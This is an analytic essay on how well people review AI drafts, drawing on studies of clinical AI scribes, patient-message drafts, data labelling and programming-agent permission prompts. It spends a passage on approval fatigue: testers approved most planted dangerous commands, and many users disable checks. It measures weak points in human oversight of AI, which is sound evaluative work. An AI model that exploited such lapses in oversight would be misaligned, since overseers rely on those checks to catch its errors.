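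People who edited human-written abstracts also kept the character of the text they received. This looks like anchoring, which could explain the pattern without assuming any special respect for AI.

Among people with at least a master's degree, learning that an abstract came from an AI reduced the share of editing that reworked whole sentences by 16 percentage points and raised the share that swapped one phrase for another by 19 points. This shift is visible in the keystroke logs but would be hidden in a simple total of edits. Da Silva and colleagues attribute it to stigma against AI text, though the logs don't record motives. The shift is worrying for oversight because swapping phrases is less likely to change the draft's underlying choices.

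In Do and colleagues' study of novices editing audio descriptions for blind viewers, a low edit rate mostly reflected a good draft. The researchers gave 30 participants two kinds of AI draft. The weaker drafts came from a bare instruction to describe the scene, and the better ones from a system that followed professional guidelines and took account of the rest of the video. Participants kept 67% of the weaker drafts and 93% of the better ones, by the researchers' index, which covers timing and playback as well as text. They finished in about 14 minutes with a better draft and 31 minutes with a weaker one.

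More editing didn't mean better review, either. Participants deleted an average of 11.3 clips per session from the weaker drafts and 1.1 from the better ones, and more than 80% of the deleted clips repeated nearby ones. Both drafts of one cooking video left out an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Of the people who wrote that description from scratch, 14 of 16 included it, compared with 5 of the 8 who edited the better draft and 1 of the 6 who edited the weaker one. These groups are tiny, but deleting repetitive clips may have left people with less attention for what was missing.

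Even sentences that people added could repeat the draft's wording. The weaker draft for a clip from the animated film *Tangled* used "the woman" for Rapunzel. One participant noticed that the draft left out that she was hiding and added a sentence about it, but still called her "the woman". Software that compares texts would count that whole sentence as the participant's own. One example can't show how often this happens, but it fits the finding that suggestions influence what people type themselves.

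Participants were also poor at correcting errors that looked plausible. In a better draft for an origami video, the instruction was to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors fixed it. Changing "turn the paper 45 degrees" to "turn the paper 90 degrees" gives a ratio of 0.92, so the most useful edit anyone made to that line would count as a very small change.

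### What an untouched clinical note means

Many doctors now use an AI scribe, software that listens to an appointment and drafts the note for the patient's record. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, warns that doctors change a median of 9% of the words in these notes and sign nearly one in seven notes without editing them. He treats both figures as evidence that good drafts make doctors less vigilant.

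*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health in July and August 2024, in which 31 doctors volunteered to use an AI scribe and used it for 7,545 notes. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply editing figures for only 960 of them. In those notes, the median share of words changed was 9.0%, and 143 notes (14.9%) had no edits. These figures describe enthusiastic early users at one health system more than two years ago.

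The vendor calculated the 9% by counting every word that a doctor added, replaced or deleted, then dividing the total by the number of words in the finished note. Correcting the AI's mistakes can therefore produce the same score as adding something the doctor never said aloud. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covers 248 notes, clinicians added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. If someone adds 50 words to produce a 200-word note, the UC Davis formula gives a 25% change, even though every word of the AI's draft is still there.

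Doctors in the pilot left 15% of the drafts untouched, but on its own that share is weak evidence of inattention. The doctors also rated 356 of the drafts for omissions, inventions, wrongly included details and bias, and found no quality concern in 68%. A perfectly attentive doctor could therefore have left about two-thirds of the drafts alone. These doctors left far fewer, so they must have edited many drafts that had nothing seriously wrong with them.

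Leaving a draft unedited is not evidence that it was safe, though. The doctors found potentially serious errors in 5.3% of the drafts they rated, including a diagnosis of diabetes for a patient who didn't have it and an instruction to start aspirin that wasn't part of the plan. If the 143 untouched notes contained such errors at the same rate, about eight of them went into patients' records uncorrected. If the doctors read every note and left only the sound ones unedited, none did. Taylor and colleagues had not yet linked the quality ratings to the editing figures, so either could be true. The doctors were also rating drafts of their own notes, and couldn't report errors they had failed to notice.

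One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words, while another changed 69.3%. The first might sign notes without reading them, or might summarise each appointment aloud so clearly that the AI makes few mistakes. Editing also varied by specialty, with a median of 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% among ear, nose and throat doctors, although the second figure comes from only 21 notes.

Taylor and colleagues use the editing percentage as a secondary indicator of note quality and also propose tracking heavily edited and unedited notes to detect changes in doctors' vigilance. A drop in editing could mean that the drafts have improved or that doctors are checking them less carefully, and telling which requires holding something else steady. If every doctor edits less in the week of a software update, the drafts have probably improved. If one doctor edits less while colleagues with the same software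 and similar patients edit as much as before, somebody should read a few of that doctor's notes.

### Approving what an agent wants to do

Users' decisions are simpler to measure with programming agents, which ask permission for particular actions and get a yes or no. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the requests Claude Code makes before it runs commands or changes files. The post calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Both posts promote a feature that replaces most of these requests with an automated check, so Anthropic had a reason to emphasise how little the requests achieve.

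A high approval rate is a poor measure of oversight. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, and someone who approves without reading would approve 100%. Ordinary variation in people's work could easily hide that one-percentage-point difference.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out requests that users never see because they approved them in advance. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

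The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is strong evidence that they don't approve everything. A plan concerns what the user wants, whereas a request to run a command often concerns a technical step that the user never planned to think about. People may think more about each approval if organisations ask for fewer and reserve them for more important matters. But a rejected plan shows only that the user wanted something different. They may have asked for another file name and overlooked the choice that would determine the result.

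To find out whether people were reading the permission requests, Anthropic needed one with a known right answer. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, though some of that drop could be because the testers who clicked fastest were the ones who got that far.

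The testers worked in a special environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Real users may do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do far better for these approvals to be a reliable safeguard. This conclusion rests on the planted commands, because the approval rate could have been 97% whether or not approvals were a reliable safeguard.

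### Telling a good draft from a careless reviewer

Someone may leave a draft almost unchanged because it is good, because she considered the alternatives and agreed with it, because she deferred to the AI, or because she didn't read it. She may also have wanted a change but decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Different explanations can apply to different parts of the same document.

Suppose two doctors each receive 100 AI drafts, ten of which contain a dangerous error. The first doctor corrects those ten and signs the others unchanged. The second rewords ten harmless drafts and signs the rest unchanged, including all ten with errors. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, and if their edits are similar in length, their average edit distances are similar. These two figures can't be used to tell the doctors apart, because neither depends on which drafts contained errors.

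Other records, such as how long a note was open before signing, can narrow the possibilities. At the reading speed assumed in the emergency department study, about 240 words a minute, its median AI note of 168 words takes around 42 seconds to read. A doctor who signs such a note after five seconds hasn't read it properly. A longer time doesn't show that the doctor did read it, because a note can stay open for ten minutes while the doctor talks to a nurse.

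It also helps to count changed decisions instead of changed characters. If the list for the tablet label includes "Should the patient take this with food?", the edit to "without" changes one decision and the edit to "Have at mealtimes" changes none, even though it changes more characters. As with the reply about the sore elbow, someone could do this by hand, and they could learn more from a sample of 30 or 40 documents than from a dashboard covering thousands.

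Setting a minimum edit rate would be a mistake. Reviewers can meet it by replacing words with synonyms, and those who already do this would look the most diligent. A maximum would be worse because it would discourage corrections.

An unchanged decision remains ambiguous even in a careful count. To resolve the ambiguity, an assessor needs evidence from outside the log, such as an independent judgement of whether the draft was right, or a test of whether the reviewer responds to a draft the assessor has deliberately altered.

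## Testing whether people catch errors in the drafts they finish

A seeded error is a known mistake that an assessor places in a draft to test whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic, for example, swapped a dangerous command into its testers' permission requests. An unchanged draft is normally hard to interpret, but here the assessor knows what is wrong with it. If the mistake is still there when the reviewer signs off, the review failed, whether the reviewer missed it or saw it and let it go.

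The test only measures whether people catch plain mistakes. Someone who catches every wrong dose may still adopt the AI's position on every judgement call, and measuring that requires a flip rate.

### How to run the test

A clinic that wants to test whether its doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients first needs mistakes that its AI could plausibly make. The best source is a set of real drafts that somebody has already checked closely, because real errors can be stranger than invented ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three commercial AI scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. Other errors are easy to overlook because the draft reads well. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) found that AI replies to patients were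 particularly weak at asking for more information, such as whether the patient had been taking an antibiotic regularly. A draft that gives confident advice without asking for such information would be a fair test.

The altered draft has to read as smoothly as the others, or the reviewer will notice the awkward edit instead of the error. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) includes sensible rules for planting errors in radiology reports. Each altered sentence gets only one error, and the change must affect the meaning, so replacing "normal" with "unremarkable" doesn't count. If the error is an omission, the missing finding must matter to the patient's care, and the report must still read naturally without it.

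Omissions are hard to plant because documents repeat facts. In the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues used, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove a fact completely, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. For example, an assessor might delete the line about a penicillin allergy but leave "avoid penicillin" in the treatment plan, so a doctor who signs the note hasn't missed much.

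The clinic then hides the altered drafts among sound ones. It can tell doctors that it runs such tests, but not which drafts are part of one. The sound drafts keep reviewers from expecting an error every time. They also let the clinic measure false alarms, which matters because a doctor who rewrites every reply will remove most errors but spend a lot of time doing it. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists read reports with up to seven planted errors each, in shuffled order and without knowing where the errors were. On the 16 reports with no planted errors, they logged only 3 errors in 32 readings, so they weren't just flagging everything.

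The clinic has to compromise on what share of drafts to alter. If half the drafts are wrong, doctors will soon become more suspicious than they are in their normal work. If one in 100 is wrong, the clinic needs 6,000 drafts to test 60 errors. The clinic should report the share it chose with the results.

Scoring should depend on whether the final reply is right, not on whether the doctor changed the draft. Each seeded error has at least three possible outcomes: the doctor corrects it, edits something else and leaves it in, or sends the draft untouched. If the doctor discards the draft and writes a new reply, that counts as a catch only if the new reply is correct on that point.

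Clinicians who didn't design the test should judge how serious each error is, preferably before the test. *RadMatch* planted only errors that were meant to be clinically significant, but when radiologists logged invented findings, they graded 71% of them as insignificant. Without independent grading, a clinic could worry about mistakes that would have harmed nobody.

The results should list the catch rate for each type of error, because an average can hide a serious weakness. No patient should receive a seeded error. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends testing message tools in an isolated environment instead of the live record system. This is safer, though doctors may read less carefully when the patients are fictional.

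### Twenty doctors and four flawed drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues ran a test like this with 20 primary care doctors and published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, the doctors came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors.

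Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address each error. Only five caught the child's ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors.

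Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft without editing it. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, four to eight doctors edited the draft but left the mistake in, and they would look attentive if judged by edit rates.

Afterwards, 75% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 90% trusted them and 95% found them helpful. They may have been right about helpfulness, since 80% also said the drafts reduced their mental workload. But a doctor who misses an error has no reason to call the draft unsafe, so surveying reviewers can't replace testing whether they catch errors.

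Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors grew less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, doctors might do even worse at work, where serious errors are probably rarer than 4 in 18. This explanation is plausible, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but Biro's team didn't test it by varying the share of flawed drafts.

The study is also small, and its four errors can't represent everything that goes wrong in medical messages. Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so we can't know how many would have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug on their own. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether AI drafts harm patients overall, but it is better evidence about oversight, because a hospital that relies on a doctor's review to make AI drafts safe needs that review to catch errors like these.

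Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors caught omissions at roughly the same rate as factual errors. This is a little surprising, since an omission leaves nothing on the page to check, but four errors are too few to establish that the rates are similar. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, found that clinicians without extra help spotted only 50.4% of the omissions in AI-written medical summaries, though this was better than Biro's doctors did.

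### Choosing whether to use a draft

At work, a doctor can ignore the AI's draft and write her own reply, and many do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. That share rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the AI's instructions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that low use is common in real-world pilots.

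People can ignore a draft without finding a mistake in it. The New York staff preferred concise, informative drafts, and doctors liked them shorter than support staff did, so some of the unused drafts may have been safe. The software also produced drafts for messages that nobody answered, which made up 80% of the total. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* mentions the effort of reading a constant stream of AI text as one possible reason for low use.

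A study at Stanford Health Care offers better evidence that people filter out errors when they choose which drafts to use. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran an AI error checker on 1,570 drafts and compared the ones clinicians used with the ones they discarded.

| | Drafts | Errors found | Errors per draft |
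|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 132 | 36 | 0.27 |
| Discarded | 1,438 | 989 | 0.69 |

If the clinicians had picked 132 drafts at random, those drafts would have contained about 86 errors instead of 36. Some of the difference may come from how easy the messages were to answer, because an easy question can lead to a better draft and also make a clinician more willing to use it. Still, a gap this large suggests that clinicians were rejecting many of the bad drafts.

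Doctors were best at rejecting drafts with obvious faults. The drafts they used were much less likely than the ones they rejected to leave part of the patient's question unanswered, include another patient's data, greet the patient by the wrong name or lack empathy. A doctor can notice most of these faults in the few seconds it takes to decide whether to keep a draft.

Some subtle clinical errors were slightly more common in the used drafts. These included failing to pass on an urgent problem (by 1.1 percentage points), leaving out advice on when to seek help (0.4 points) and omitting other possible diagnoses (0.3 points). The researchers had expected people to miss subtle errors, but these differences are weak evidence of that. One draft is 0.8% of 132, so even the largest difference amounts to one or two drafts.

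The AI checker is also inaccurate. When a doctor reviewed 100 of the messages, the checker had found only 58% of the errors the doctor identified, and the doctor agreed with only 44% of the errors it flagged. It may be especially likely to miss omissions. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error. Depending on the design, the judges scored the note with the error lower in 79–94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when something had been left out. Guessing would give 50%. If the Stanford checker has the same weakness, it could have missed many omissions in both groups. Because it examined the drafts before clinicians edited them, we also don't know how many of the 36 errors reached a patient.

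These results are compatible with Biro's. Clinicians at Stanford discarded many drafts with obvious faults, whereas Biro and colleagues asked doctors to review and edit every draft, including two that sounded reasonable but missed an emergency. An assessor will underrate doctors who throw bad drafts away if the test covers only editing, and overrate them if it counts every discarded draft as a caught error.

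### Checking an AI's figures against a table

Medical replies are hard to score because doctors can disagree about them. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the United States for a task with right answers. Participants saw tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made in an earlier project.

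Each participant saw ten tables. In the first three, the AI's figures were either all right or all wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the other seven, four of the AI's figures were wrong. Only these seven tables counted towards the main scores, and participants judged about two-thirds of them correctly.

The catch rate depended on the type of error. People caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught 31% of errors that could be spotted only by applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. When a correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of counting emissions from electricity, 21% of people accepted it.

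Each rate comes from very few tables, so the exact percentages may not hold for other documents. But the gap is large, which suggests that the officer with the charity's report would be much more likely to catch a mistyped figure than a misapplied definition of a trainee.

Three wrong figures at the start did not make people more careful with the rest. Neither did a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10%, although it may have been too small to matter. People spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so time spent on a page is a poor indicator of whether the reviewer has found a problem.

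Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. Those participants accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. The abstract presents the first effect as a harm and leaves out the second. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Whether the extra typing hurts therefore depends on the work. Requiring it would be a bad choice for checking drug doses, where one missed error can do far more harm than several false alarms.

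People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than people who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity did, though fewer than half of the participants answered the attitude survey. An employer could reasonably include some sceptics among its reviewers. But because attitudes can't be assigned at random, the experiment doesn't show that making people more sceptical would make them more accurate.

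The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so it doesn't show how many errors people would have made when extracting the figures themselves. The participants were paid volunteers. An accountant who works with emissions reports would presumably do much better on the rules, which is a good reason to run a seeded-error test on the people who will sign.

### Correcting labels and questions that a model wrote

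People who prepare data for AI systems often finish a model's work too. A model labels thousands of texts, for instance by topic or tone, and annotators approve or correct the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators did subjective labelling tasks, some with a model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw suggestions were no faster, but they were more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's.

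The labels were subjective, so the annotators weren't necessarily wrong to accept the model's suggestions. But the researchers then used the reviewed labels to grade the model by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or flags too many. On some labels, the score was as much as 0.56 higher than when they graded the model against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. The reviewers had, in effect, copied some of the model's answers into the answer key. Whoever writes the key for a seeded-error test should therefore do so before seeing the AI's draft.

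A high correction rate can also be misleading. In *DisastQA* (2026), a model drafted test questions about disaster management, and annotators rewrote 30–45% of them, depending on the component. The paper describes every finished item as precise and factually complete, but showing that would require planted errors or a separate expert check.

People also miss things when they work without AI. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a paper on what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators recorded their own judgement before they saw the model's. The model's labels included some they had overlooked. One was for the Italian sentence "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is a vegetarian.

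Fox and colleagues also checked 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with the consultation transcript, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard is strict, because a concise note can properly leave things out, but the results show why an assessor should also test the same people without AI. Removing the AI won't make patients safer if doctors who miss a third of the problems in its drafts make just as many mistakes on their own.

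### How many hazards might get through

A hospital can combine two rates to estimate how many dangerous drafts its reviewers let through. Suppose 7% of 1,000 drafts are hazardous and reviewers miss 70% of the hazards:

1,000 × 0.07 × 0.70 = 49

Reviewers stop 21 of the 70 hazardous drafts and approve and send the other 49. The hospital's records will list every reply as reviewed by a doctor.

The two rates come from different studies, so 49 is an illustration rather than a forecast. The six cancer doctors judged 7% of the AI replies unsafe to send unedited and 58% acceptable as written, according to Mass General Brigham, where several of the researchers worked. In Biro's study, 65–75% of the doctors missed each of the four errors, and 70% is the midpoint. Those were primary care doctors reviewing different drafts, with errors that the researchers had selected. The 7% includes only hazards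 that the cancer doctors noticed. These may be easier to spot than Biro's errors, so doctors may miss fewer than 70% of them. Any hazards that the cancer doctors overlooked would raise the total.

The hazard rate also depends on how strictly someone counts. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of notes from three AI scribes, found failures in 28% to 97% of the sampled notes, depending on the standard. Not all of those failures were dangerous, but a hospital should define "hazard" before it quotes a rate.

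The calculation also assumes that doctors use every draft. If they use only 200 of the 1,000, roughly the share in New York, and those are as risky as the rest, the drafts they use contain 14 hazards and about 10 get through. If choosing which drafts to use also removes hazards as effectively as it removed errors in general at Stanford, about 4 get through. The last figure is probably too low, because clinicians may be less likely to reject a draft that misjudges urgency, the main hazard in the cancer study, than one with the wrong name in the greeting.

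### What a perfect score proves

Now suppose the clinic seeds 60 errors and its doctors catch all 60. Their true miss rate could still be about 5%, because doctors who miss 5% of errors would catch 60 in a row about once in 22 tests (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046).

More generally, if doctors miss a share *m* of errors, the chance that they catch all *n* is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *m* for which this chance is 5%:

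*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 60, the limit is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of errors gives nearly the same answer, except in very small tests.

| Seeded errors, all caught | Upper limit on the true miss rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Each of Biro's doctors faced four errors, which is far too few to grade an individual. A doctor who misses half of all errors will still catch four out of four once in 16 tries, so the one participant with a perfect score may have been careful or lucky. A test with 60 errors split evenly among four types has 15 of each, and a perfect score on 15 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 18% for that type. A clinic should want a result for each type of error, and that requires a much larger test.

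Even a 5% miss rate would let through only three or four of the 70 hazardous drafts, instead of 49. But the formula treats the 60 results as independent, and they are less informative if three doctors produced them all or if the errors closely resemble one another. The limit also applies only to the kinds of error in the test, so doctors who catch 60 misspelt medicine names could still miss a blood clot.

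## Deciding whether a person should edit the draft at all

A reviewer who catches every seeded error can still make a draft worse. People who finish drafts also rewrite clear sentences, cut sound arguments and add points of their own. If the AI writes better than they do, the edited draft may end up closer to their standard than to the AI's. An organisation needs to know what it wants from the person before it asks for edits.

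### Stronger models, the same final grade

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and randomly assigned each of them either a chatbot running one of 13 language models, from Llama-2 to GPT-5, or no AI. One task was to choose between three steel suppliers for a $50 million transit hub. Another was to explain why a colleague's analysis of sales data might be misleading. Each task paid $15, plus $15 more if an expert with over five years' experience in the field graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

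Five of the nine tasks needed no outside tools, so Merali could also have experts grade answers that the models wrote alone.

| Who produced the answer | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| People with AI | 4.3 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6, and above 6 for the best |

When models worked alone, their grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in the amount of computation used to train them. When people used the same models, the grade stayed near 4.3 regardless of the model. People seemed to improve the weak models' work and make the strong models' work worse. Better models did save people time, with each year of progress cutting the time per task by about 8%.

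This cost the participants money. Anyone who pasted the whole task into one of the best models and submitted its answer would probably have earned the bonus, but the average person working with AI did not do well enough to earn it.

### How much weight the flat line can bear

The estimated change for people with AI is −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% interval runs from about −0.33 to +0.27, so a modest improvement is quite possible. A line drawn by eye through the average grade for each model rises by about 0.3 points. Merali's line is flatter because it gives more weight to models with more participants and adjusts for task difficulty.

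The difference between the two slopes is better supported. It is 0.54 points, with an interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.0, which is probably too narrow because it treats every answer as independent when the answers came from only about a dozen models. The data still support the claim that people captured less than the full improvement the models showed alone, but they don't establish that people captured none of it.

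Participants may never have seen the strong drafts, which is a bigger problem for applying this result to finishing. They wrote their own prompts in a chat window, while the models working alone received the full task. Someone who asked GPT-5 only for a list of negotiating tactics, then wrote the memo herself, would not have damaged a 6-point draft. Merali writes that participants "actively degrade" the output, but the experiment can't show whether the cause was bad editing, bad prompting, or people stopping once the work seemed good enough.

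The participants also came mainly from an online research platform. Screening rejected about 90% of applicants, and 79% of participants had at least three years of experience. But they were working for strangers on invented companies, and the instructions contained every relevant fact. A real procurement manager might know that one supplier's best foreman has just left, but these tasks gave participants no chance to use such knowledge. The graders assessed quality and had no reason to consider who would be accountable for the choice of supplier or whose interests it served.

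These points don't justify assuming that human edits improve a draft by default. The strongest models in the experiment are now more than a year old, so the gap between an AI's own work and the version people produce by editing it could easily be wider today.

### What happens across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Most involved older, non-generative AI, so the results are best treated as historical. The paper measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the human-AI combination scored 2.3 points lower.

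In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone followed their earlier analysis with *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI. They used AI agents to find and code 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **2024 analysis** | | |
| Human with AI against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Human with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
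| … in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| **2026 analysis** | | |
| Human with AI against human alone | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Human with AI against the better of the two | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

Both analyses found that AI helps people, but that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone. The second finding is less certain in the 2026 analysis, because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and the loss shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the better of two noisy averages tends to overstate true performance.

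In a decision task, people pick from a fixed set of options, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. A draft looks like a creation task, but it also contains dozens of small decisions, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. People working with AI did relatively well on creation tasks in 2024, though that estimate comes from only 34 results and the true effect could be zero. For creative work, *Generative AI and Creativity* found that people with AI beat people without it by 0.27, while AI alone and people alone were about equal (−0.05).

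Why would adding a second opinion make things worse? Suppose *B* is the share of cases that both the person and the AI would get right alone, and *D* is the share that exactly one of them would get right. If the person settles a share *s* of those disagreements correctly, and no one finds the answer when both are wrong, then

combined accuracy = *B* + *s* × *D*

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, both were right on about 40% of the reviews and only one was right on about 48%. Always siding with the AI would have settled 69% of these disagreements correctly, but people settled only about 60% correctly. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the same kind of AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%.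 Under the same assumption, people settled about 86% of those disagreements correctly. People who know a subject well seem to be better at telling when the AI is wrong about it.

People can fail by trusting their own judgment too much as well as too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

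People working with an AI can do better than the AI alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. GPT-4o alone scored 71% and the average person alone scored 55.5%, but people who worked with GPT-4o improved by about 24 percentage points and outscored it. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann then reanalysed an experiment where people received the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it.

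A person who receives a finished draft is much more like the second group. I expect her to add more if she can question the AI about the draft than if she can only edit it, although multiple-choice questions are very different from a report.

### The argument for leaving doctors out

Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla made the strongest form of this objection in an August 2026 commentary in the medical journal JAMA. According to *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, they argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors who use it. Medical Economics reports that they rely on the 2024 meta-analysis and on a review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. epocrates reports that GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76% for doctors using it.

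The argument is strong for tasks where the AI has a proven lead, but there is less evidence about medicine than the commentary suggests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies for *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. Doctors with AI scored 4.9 percentage points higher on diagnosis and management than doctors without it, but the likely result in a new setting ranged from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Two studies of diagnostic accuracy were too imprecise to support a conclusion. In a Stanford-led trial described in The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, doctors who used a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, so adding a doctor neither helped nor hurt.

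Test cases also don't cover the whole job. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can outscore doctors using AI on complex reasoning, but notes that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of practice. A doctor may still be worth keeping for work the tests leave out.

### Four purposes and the acts that serve them

Organisations usually ask one reviewer to do several jobs at once, and then judge the whole arrangement by one number.

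| Purpose of the human step | Act it calls for | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Raising quality | Edit | Graders who don't know which is which prefer the edited version |
| Catching rare serious errors | Check against a source | The reviewer catches seeded errors |
| Supplying values or local knowledge | Choose | The outcome follows the person's view rather than the AI's lean |
| Carrying responsibility | Veto | The person can refuse, and sometimes does |

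Merali's experiment and the meta-analyses mostly bear on the first row. They give an employer reason to test whether editing helps instead of assuming it does. The test takes little effort: experts could blindly grade the edited and unedited versions of 50 drafts, and the employer could stop routine editing if the unedited versions score higher. Sometimes editing will improve the drafts. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), revision raised the quality of research proposals by an average of 0.18 points (95% interval 0.07 to 0.30). Teams of people with AI gained 0.13 points and all-human teams gained 0.24, a difference that could be due to chance.

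Average grades are almost useless for judging whether a reviewer catches rare but serious errors. Suppose one draft in 100 contains an error that should cut its grade from 6 to 0. A reviewer who catches every such error raises the average by 0.06 points, which is too little for an experiment of Merali's size to detect. She could be well worth her salary even if she made the prose slightly worse. But that is true only if she catches the errors, and the doctors in Biro's study missed most of theirs. She also doesn't have to rewrite the draft to check it. She can compare it with the patient's record and correct only what is wrong.

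Local knowledge is easier to defend as a reason to edit, because the AI often has no access to it. In one exchange that Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce, the doctor kept the AI's first paragraph and added details about the patient to the second. People can also supply what they know without editing anything. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a 2025 study in which doctors' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. When a choice depends on values, such as whether to help more people or the worst off, no grader can mark an answer as correct, so a meta-analysis of accuracy can't show that the AI should make the choice.

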